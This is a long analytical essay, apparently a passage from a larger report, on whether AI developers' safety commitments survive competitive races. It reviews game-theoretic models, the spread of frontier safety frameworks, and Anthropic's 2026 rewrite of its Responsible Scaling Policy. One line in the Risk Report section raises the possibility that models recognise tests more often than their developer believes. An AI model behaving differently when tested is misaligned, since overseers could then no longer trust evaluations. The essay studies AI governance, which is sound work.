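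The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab requires a month to remove only 1.7% of the hazard. That is about seven times what the common rule requires, instead of 33 times. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below roughly 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed pace. Gan points out that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, though, which should be more dangerous.

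### One company's restraint, and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, one lab holding back alone also lowers the risk, but by less than if all three labs did so. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of computing power, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit applies to all three. A milder limit of 10% lowers the risk to 68% if one lab adopts it and to 52% if all three do.

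An 18-point drop is still large if the stakes are what Gan supposes, so unilateral commitments aren't necessarily useless, but the model shows that a lab has a strong reason to abandon one. A voluntary pledge by all three labs has the same problem. At the common pace, each lab could gain by speeding up again while the others held back, so the pledge would not last without enforcement.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits that does not limit speed. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up. It could make the race less dangerous if the audits lead companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Labs respond to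 the lower danger by racing harder and put all their remaining computing power into research. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4%.

This judgment is only about incentives. Gan did not model whether the auditors would find anything, or whether a company would slow down by delaying a release because of what they found.

Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the labs as much as a common rule would, in which every lab publishes its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would make all the labs' models more dangerous, so each lab would take into account the full hazard of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and Gan doesn't account for the foreign rivals who would also read the research.

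### More rivals, and promises that rivals believe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do the company more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

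In Gan's model, too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs racing, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. An earlier model by Polborn (2025) uses different assumptions. In it, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. All the players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. If this model is closer to the truth, it is more useful to know which company cares least about safety than how many companies there are.

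Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a promise by one company. In their model, if a company can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one lab can make rivals either slow down or speed up. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps regardless of who wins. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals don't react to a small change, but they do slow down if one lab stops almost completely.

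Nobody has measured that ratio for real AI companies. Much of what the companies have promised also fails the "credibly" condition, because rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a framework that its author can rewrite when it becomes burdensome.

### Shared danger as a reason to hold back

In the models so far, developers choose a strategy once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

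The two firms can "pace", meaning that they advance together as fast as safety does, or they can race, which moves them forward faster by 1 − g. When both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when they pace. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is lower than that, they prefer to race, so pacing can't last. If the risk is higher than (1 − g)α, it outweighs even what a leading firm gains from its own progress while its rival races, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader would do better to slow down for a while on its own.

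Between those two levels of risk, either pacing or racing can sustain itself. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the levels are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. An announced commitment might help, even without a penalty for breaking it, by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

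Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's new models become visible, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a delay, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example with a risk of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 in the model's units, while racing is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.42 if it never does. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, secret racing becomes better than pacing once the delay exceeds about 0.61 units of time, or only 0.09 if the risk is 0.6. The time unit is abstract, so only the comparison between these delays is meaningful. When the risk is above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

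This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals can add danger. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so the same information acts as a deterrent. Companies that release model after model can also respond later, at least until one of them can win outright. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that can't restart once they stop. If the firms monitor each other too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster is certain, but fast enough monitoring eliminates it.

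These results depend on the firms themselves losing from a disaster. Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) treats building AGI as an investment that a company can make now or later, and finds that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves. Tan calculates how much legal liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Fudenberg and Koh build that condition in by assuming that a disaster wipes out both firms' profits. They leave out harm to everyone else, which would strengthen the case for restraint if the firms cared about it. They also leave out pessimists' main worry, a final prize for winning the race. In their model, profits keep growing with capability and neither firm can ever win.

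### When restraint gives way

In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research and keeps that share for the whole takeoff. The model therefore predicts how hard labs race, but not when they would break a promise. With the importance of a head start held constant, labs devote 33% of their computing power to research if a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months, 50% if it would last 18, and the maximum of 95% if it would last 12. Each month is more dangerous in a shorter takeoff, so a lab gains less safety by slowing down, because it is exposed to that danger for longer. Like the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, this suggests that companies that expect a quick finish will hold back less from the start.

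Three quarters of the hazard in Gan's 18-month scenario falls in the last three months, so those months would be a good place to look for a change in behaviour. A lab that could adjust its pace might hold back mainly in those months, or it might decide that it was too close to winning, or already too exposed, to stop. The scenario can't show either response because the share is fixed.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is still the clearest support for the idea that commitments hold early and fail late. Formal models of an AI race add more specific ways this could happen. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied pacts in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower gives up one line of development. In their model, when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A pact could therefore hold for years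 and then fail because automated research widened the gap or the follower caught up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can also fail late, but under narrower conditions. Evenly matched firms pause when they are slightly past the safety threshold, but race again if they are far past it, because safety would take too long to catch up and waiting would be dangerous. Companies could reach that point if AI sped up capability research much more than safety research. Restraint could also fail if companies kept their best models hidden for longer. Someone with enough access could observe either change.

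Otherwise, the firms in the model race while AI is safely below the threshold, since holding back would gain them nothing, and slow down when they reach it. This is nearly the opposite of what pessimists predict. A higher shared risk makes pacing easier to sustain, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. On this view, a company that hurries today may still stop later, and its record before the threshold is weak evidence of what it will do there.

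The models' predictions about timing differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether the private prize for reaching human-level AI first grows faster, as companies get close, than the danger they all share. The models can't settle which assumption is right, since the prize and the danger are both inputs. A company's behaviour also depends on what its leaders believe about the danger. A leader who puts the risk at 5% has much less reason to wait than one who puts it at 75%, even if they face the same rivals.

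## The case that commitments can hold: reputation and self-preservation

If commitments weaken as AI approaches human level, it is because companies gain by breaking them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies often gain more by keeping them, since a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, and rivals then have to match it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, is hopeful for a different reason. She doubts that a company gains from coming first if its own AI is likely to destroy it.

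### Competing on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and competition then pushes the others to adopt it. He says the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice. When one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to negotiate anything.

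Amodei says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, though he gives no examples. Presumably a customer or journalist who gets a safety report from one company starts asking the others for one. Regulators can make the change last. When Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, it hoped that similar policies would become industry standards or inform new laws. Legislators can more easily require something that several companies already do, and once the law requires it, the practice no longer depends on reputation.

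Anthropic also expected the framework to give its own staff a reason to build safeguards, because they couldn't launch a model until certain safeguards were ready. The company says this worked, and that the need to comply led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### How far the frameworks spread, and why

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By August 2024 METR counted three companies with detailed policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other two being OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition counted twelve. This is how many of the twelve included each of the elements that METR looked for:

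| Element of the framework | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Plans for internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

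The frameworks also tend to cover the same dangers, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks focus less on catastrophe and more on the risks of particular uses.

It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, but METR counted only three companies with frameworks almost a year after the first one. The other nine published theirs after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments had obtained a promise of such a document. METR also says that it introduced the concept in 2023, so the companies may have been responding partly to an outside group. Dubach makes the general point in *Two Anthropics* that regulatory pressure could explain the similarity just as well.

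The Seoul promise and Anthropic's example together still didn't get every signatory to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two others, IBM and Samsung, whose documents did not address severe risks from frontier models in the same way.

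A cleaner example came in September 2026, when Amodei promised embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, access close to an employee's. Within days, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. No law required this, and Amodei's promise was the obvious prompt. But by December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter *thezvi* that the companies were letting evaluators in without the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

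### What rivals copy, and what it costs to lead

The main objection to the race to the top is that companies copy whichever commitments are easy to make. METR's figures partly fit this objection. All twelve companies have a clause on updating their framework, while only eight have conditions for halting development. Eight of twelve is still a lot for such a serious promise, but writing the promise down is easier than stopping development when the conditions are met.

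Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but chose to wait because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. If so, it is evidence that a company will sometimes give up money for safety. But other companies did not follow Anthropic's example, and the race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

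Anthropic's own assessment in February 2026 was less harsh than press reports made it sound. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, wrote for CNN that the company was suggesting the race to the top hadn't played out. But Anthropic listed the spread of frameworks among its successes, along with the weapons filters that some rivals had adopted and the new laws in California, New York and the EU. It was disappointed about coordination and federal action. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the American federal government had moved slowly.

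Anthropic said that it had managed the safeguards for its current models alone and at reasonable cost, but that those for much more capable models, such as protection against the best-equipped state hackers, might be impossible without collective action. If so, no company could set an example by adopting them on its own, which would matter more in the last stage before human-level AI than other companies' failure to copy its documents.

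A company's example can also lead others to weaken their commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten framework, the AI governance research organisation GovAI hoped that rivals would adopt the new reports the framework requires, but worried that they would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If companies do follow the leader, a leader that loosens its rules does more damage than an ordinary company would.

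Mowshowitz objects that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it has one of the best models, and that it must race to have one. Anthropic's rivals then feel pressure to match both its safety practices and its speed. Mowshowitz considers those practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so he doesn't think spreading them makes up for the faster race. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" here, but says the method still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei may still be right, but his advice is hard to separate from his company's interests.

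The recruits' motives are also in doubt. Mowshowitz points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter. Amodei said on a podcast in 2025 that Anthropic had lost fewer people than other companies to Meta's enormous pay packages, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, The Next Web repeated an Axios report in which an unnamed source said Amodei had grown worried that new staff were coming for the money. Both claims are thin evidence, but if the second is right, fewer recruits now care about the practices that Amodei wants them to mention.

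Even a strong reputation may not be enough once the stakes are high. Suppose that in the repeated game described earlier, a breach also reduces the company's payoff by 10 through lost staff and customers. If the company gains 5 from cheating, the breach leaves it worse off immediately. If it gains 30, it still comes out 20 ahead, and the minimum weight it must place on the future to keep its commitment falls only from 0.93 to 0.89. A penalty large enough to deter a breach early on therefore makes little difference later, unless it grows with the gain from cheating.

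The recruiting penalty for breaking safety commitments might even shrink. Companies compete for researchers because they need them. If AI took over most of the research, each additional recruit would be worth less to a company, and it would have less reason to care what recruits think of its safety practices. The people still directing the research could have a great deal of influence, but they would already work at the company.

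### When first place loses its value

Grace makes the argument from self-preservation in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), using three games. Two players each choose whether to build something or hold back, and building lowers a player's payoff by 1. The first game is an ordinary arms race, in which a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the second, which Grace calls the "suicide race", if either player builds, both lose everything they have. In the third, if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both are ruined, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the arms race.

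These are one company's payoffs in each game:

| | No chance of ruin (prisoner's dilemma) | 50% chance of ruin (stag hunt) | Certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The company builds, its rival holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| The company holds back, its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

When there is no chance of ruin, a company does better by building whatever its rival does, but when ruin is certain, building is never the better choice. In the stag hunt between these extremes, the company does best to copy its rival. If the rival holds back, the company gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If the rival builds, the company gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Both companies can therefore hold back out of self-interest, as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

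The amount of trust they need depends on the danger. Call the chance of ruin p, and the company's confidence that its rival will hold back q. Holding back is then worth −10(1 − q), while building is worth q(9 − 20p) + (1 − q)(−1 − 10p). Holding back is at least as good when

q ≥ 0.9/p − 1.

At a 50% chance of ruin, the company must be at least 80% confident that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice. The required confidence falls to 50% at a 60% chance of ruin, and to 20% at a 75% chance. Below a 45% chance, the company does better by building even if the rival is certain to hold back. Above 90%, it does better by holding back whatever the rival does. On Grace's payoffs, then, the more dangerous AI looks, the easier it is for rivals to hold back together.

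A 45% chance of ruin is far higher than most experts expect, but the figure depends on Grace's payoffs, which she says are made up. In them, ruin is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If ruin is scored as -100 instead of -10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of ruin reaches about 8%, and at 10% the company again needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10% includes values on both sides of that 8% threshold, so it doesn't settle whether building alone is worthwhile.

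Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt the easier problem, since anything that would secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma would also secure it there. Grace argues that people often coordinate without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because people know it would do them no good, so no treaty is needed to prevent it. If advanced AI is dangerous enough, good information about the danger could achieve much of what people expect from binding promises.

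Grace also tried a model in which the rival is already racing and puts nothing into safety. She assumed that unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its builders intend, has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and that half of a company's safety work also helps its rival. Putting everything into safety cuts the company's chance of coming first from 50% to zero. In the model it should still do so, because it is better for the rival to win with half the possible safety than for the company to win with almost none. Grace warns that the model is probably not very good, but it offers a reason to publish safety research, which is also one of the ways Amodei expects the race to the top to work.

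### Recent versions of the argument

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses to take every precaution. Whether a state should race or pause depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be.

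In a winner-take-all contest between two equally capable states, where a small advantage counts for a lot, the model's formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

States behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses even if the other state races. The follower races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Companies differ from states in many ways, so the numbers don't carry over, but the pattern might, with a leading company's sincere restraint tempting the company in second place to race.

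Company leaders have begun to make parts of this argument. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models become critically capable, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In his November essay, he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a plain statement of self-preservation, but it rests entirely on Anthropic's own judgment. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice in time and then stop.

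### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

A stag hunt leads both companies to hold back only if both know they are in one. Suppose one company puts the chance of ruin at 60% and its rival puts it at 20%. On Grace's original payoffs, the optimistic rival expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds, and no assurance from the first company will change its mind. The pessimistic company now gets −10 by holding back and −7 by building, so it builds too, even though it believes the race will probably end in ruin. In its position, only a company that put the chance of ruin above 90% would hold back.

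This is probably the most serious problem for the self-preservation view, and it gets worse as more companies join. If each company independently had a 10% chance of being too optimistic to hold back, the chance of at least one such company would be 27% among three companies and 65% among ten. Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player determines how much restraint can last, also supports this concern. Roussel and colleagues assume that all states agree on how bad a loss of control would be, and leave the problem for later work.

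The people who run AI companies are also unlikely to be typical, since someone who thought the work would probably kill everyone would have had a good reason not to start. Amodei writes that he wondered early on whether to work in the field at all, and decided that the right choices could make the risks very small. Others who asked the same question will have decided against it, so they don't run AI companies.

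Agreement about the odds might not be enough either. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experimental race, two players who were always safe could expect to earn more than two who were always unsafe once the maximum risk passed about 13%. The players faced levels far above that. Their game differs from Grace's because the unsafe move still paid more in every round and the risk fell on whoever made it. But the players seemed indifferent to a higher risk, which casts doubt on the theory that executives slow down because they see danger.

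Companies can also agree about the danger and still race, if each trusts itself more than its rivals to build AI safely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example with states. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. China could reason the same way about the United States. Each would then be racing to keep the other from building a superintelligence, though neither would have started alone.

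AI companies have a history of reasoning like this. Fortune reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was emphasizing commercial products too much. Amodei still rejects a pause in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Grace answers that if nobody knows how to make the system safe, a more careful winner doesn't help, and rushing to win leaves less time to find out how. Her answer is persuasive if alignment is far from solved, but it would do little to persuade an executive who thinks their company has nearly solved it.

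Katzke and Futerman still think that trust could lead states to hold back from building superintelligence. In their example, the United States would hold back if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10%. They suggest a conditional commitment, but describe a public statement as a relatively weak way to make one, since a state that breaks it mainly loses credibility. Most of the promises AI companies have made are also public statements.

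### What each view predicts near human level

If Amodei is right, safety practices should keep spreading as models approach human level, including those that take a lot of time or money. A company that loosens its rules should have more trouble hiring and come under pressure to restore them. Rivals should follow the leader whether it tightens or loosens its rules. The erosion argument predicts that frameworks will loosen as the potential rewards grow, whatever the leader does and however good its reputation. Anthropic was the first to publish a framework and later rewrote it, so what its rivals did with theirs after February 2026 is useful evidence on both arguments.

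If self-preservation motivates companies' restraint, that restraint should follow the evidence of danger. Companies might race for years, then slow down abruptly after a bad accident or a test result that frightens their own staff, even with rivals close behind. They should then stay slow for as long as they believe the danger remains and see their rivals slowing too. If the erosion argument is right, the same accident would cause a short interruption at most, because each month would by then be worth more than before. The pauses of 2026 are the first real chance to compare the two views. The self-preservation view also implies that when restraint fails, the first company to abandon it will be the one that is least worried or the one that has fallen behind, even if another company is closer to human-level AI.

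## The case for conditional promises: Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 February 2026, it withdrew the policy's strictest promise, which was to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under version 3.0, whether Anthropic has to wait depends mostly on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Its critics doubt that a promise with that condition will ever restrain a company.

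### What the earlier versions required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The first version, from September 2023, stated the same rule more bluntly, saying that Anthropic would pause if its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to make them safe.

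Under version 2 of the policy, if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic first had to look for temporary measures that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If it found none, it had to withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. It also couldn't train another model as capable until it had the security such a model required.

Both versions allowed exceptions, though. In the first, Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. Version 2 had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to act.

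Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) slightly overstates the change when it says that the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Until February 2026, Anthropic had to stop unless it could point to a reckless rival. The main change was to the default, since Anthropic may now continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or are being careful.

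### Plans, reports and recommendations

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive and teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

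Anthropic puts its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method that found ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of success. It reported finishing in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. This is a real and fairly specific achievement, although Anthropic assessed the result itself and would not have had to stop anything if it had failed.

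Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that its models' benefits justify their risks. Earlier versions of the policy listed the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) instead argues from claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and discusses how each could be wrong. For example, it considers that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

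The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy decide whether the case is good enough. They need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic must then also publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors. The old policy did not require Anthropic to show its reasoning in this way, so version 3.0 is probably an improvement in this respect.

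Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that passes the automated-research threshold) and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop the company.

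GovAI hoped that rivals would copy these reports but feared that rivals would also weaken their own commitments. Both could happen, since a rival can publish similar reports while dropping its duty to stop.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 deals with competitors in Appendix A, which covers three situations. Only two of them require Anthropic to delay anything.

| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic must do |
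|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for its own | Delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
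| A rival has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The largest gap is the case pessimists worry about most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has no duty to wait, because it isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all careful. It also usually has no duty to wait when it can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often, because both duties to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors.

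A less obvious gap is that a model could pass Anthropic's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons without triggering either duty to delay, because "highly capable" refers only to automated research. Anthropic promises to apply at least its existing level of protection to more of the likely routes to such a weapon, and to advise policymakers about the worst ones. It may well decide to hold the model back too, which version 2 would have required if its safeguards weren't good enough.

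### Four revisions, and a threshold met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the same three situations as in February. The only addition to Appendix A came in April, when Anthropic wrote that it could pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The appendix is therefore not a complete list of reasons to pause, but the addition doesn't require Anthropic to pause in any new situation.

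Other revisions expanded the Long-Term Benefit Trust's oversight and reduced the number of employees who can see full reports. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all of its regular-clearance staff, citing secrecy and the company's growth. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees.

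Anthropic also changed what counts as highly capable, and both duties to delay depend on that definition. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with the two tests described earlier, one about replacing Anthropic's researchers and the other about doubling the pace of AI progress. The second test at first required only that progress be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much.

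Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old pace. This meets the main condition in the April test, because AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but it doesn't meet the July test, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that in a case like this the existing trend might continue. The reasoning is sensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach, and it came a week before 15 July, the date as of which the next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models.

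By then Anthropic was close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

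On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, since the policy lets Anthropic count expected acceleration as well as acceleration it has already seen. But outsiders can't check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

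This is the first real test of Appendix A, which probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay. If the new models are imminent, Anthropic meets half the condition for being clearly ahead. It would still need clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to claim when OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern. There is also no strong evidence that every close competitor can show its risks are contained. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had already promised an account of where the company stood against the policy.

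Anthropic has also postponed training its next model, though it decided to do so before announcing that it had met the threshold. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in a personal newsletter, the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing of 26 October. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He presented this and related steps as voluntary, and hoped to formalise them over time. In mid-November, Zinner had found nothing newer than the August Risk Report on Anthropic's policy page. So as far as the published rules go, Anthropic could have chosen not to delay.

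### Anthropic's defence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't have helped anyone if the company had stopped training models, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In its policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. It reasons that if a careful developer stops, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence other developers.

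This justifies dropping the promise only if a pause by one lab alone would do little good or some harm. The formal models give only partial support for that. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint considerably lowers the chance of catastrophe, but all the labs in that model are equally dangerous. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, its pause would reduce the risk by less. Its safety research might also outweigh the risk its models add. That depends on how much of the research requires being at the frontier and how much of it other labs use, and Anthropic is judging its own importance when it answers either question.

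Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a long post and put more weight on the old policy's thresholds, which he thought fitted the science badly. Anthropic had to say years ahead which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards would be enough, and then found that it couldn't always tell from its tests whether a model had reached a threshold. It now calls lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". Anthropic has also changed the new threshold twice in five months and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

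A bad threshold can make a company less safe. If crossing a vague line would stop all the company's work, staff have a reason to decide that they haven't quite crossed it, and they spend time arguing about the test instead of reducing the risk. They can more easily report honestly that a model is dangerous if the report doesn't automatically shut the company down. This seems to me the better half of the defence, but it is an argument for clearer thresholds or more flexible safeguards, not for dropping the duty to wait when a rival is close.

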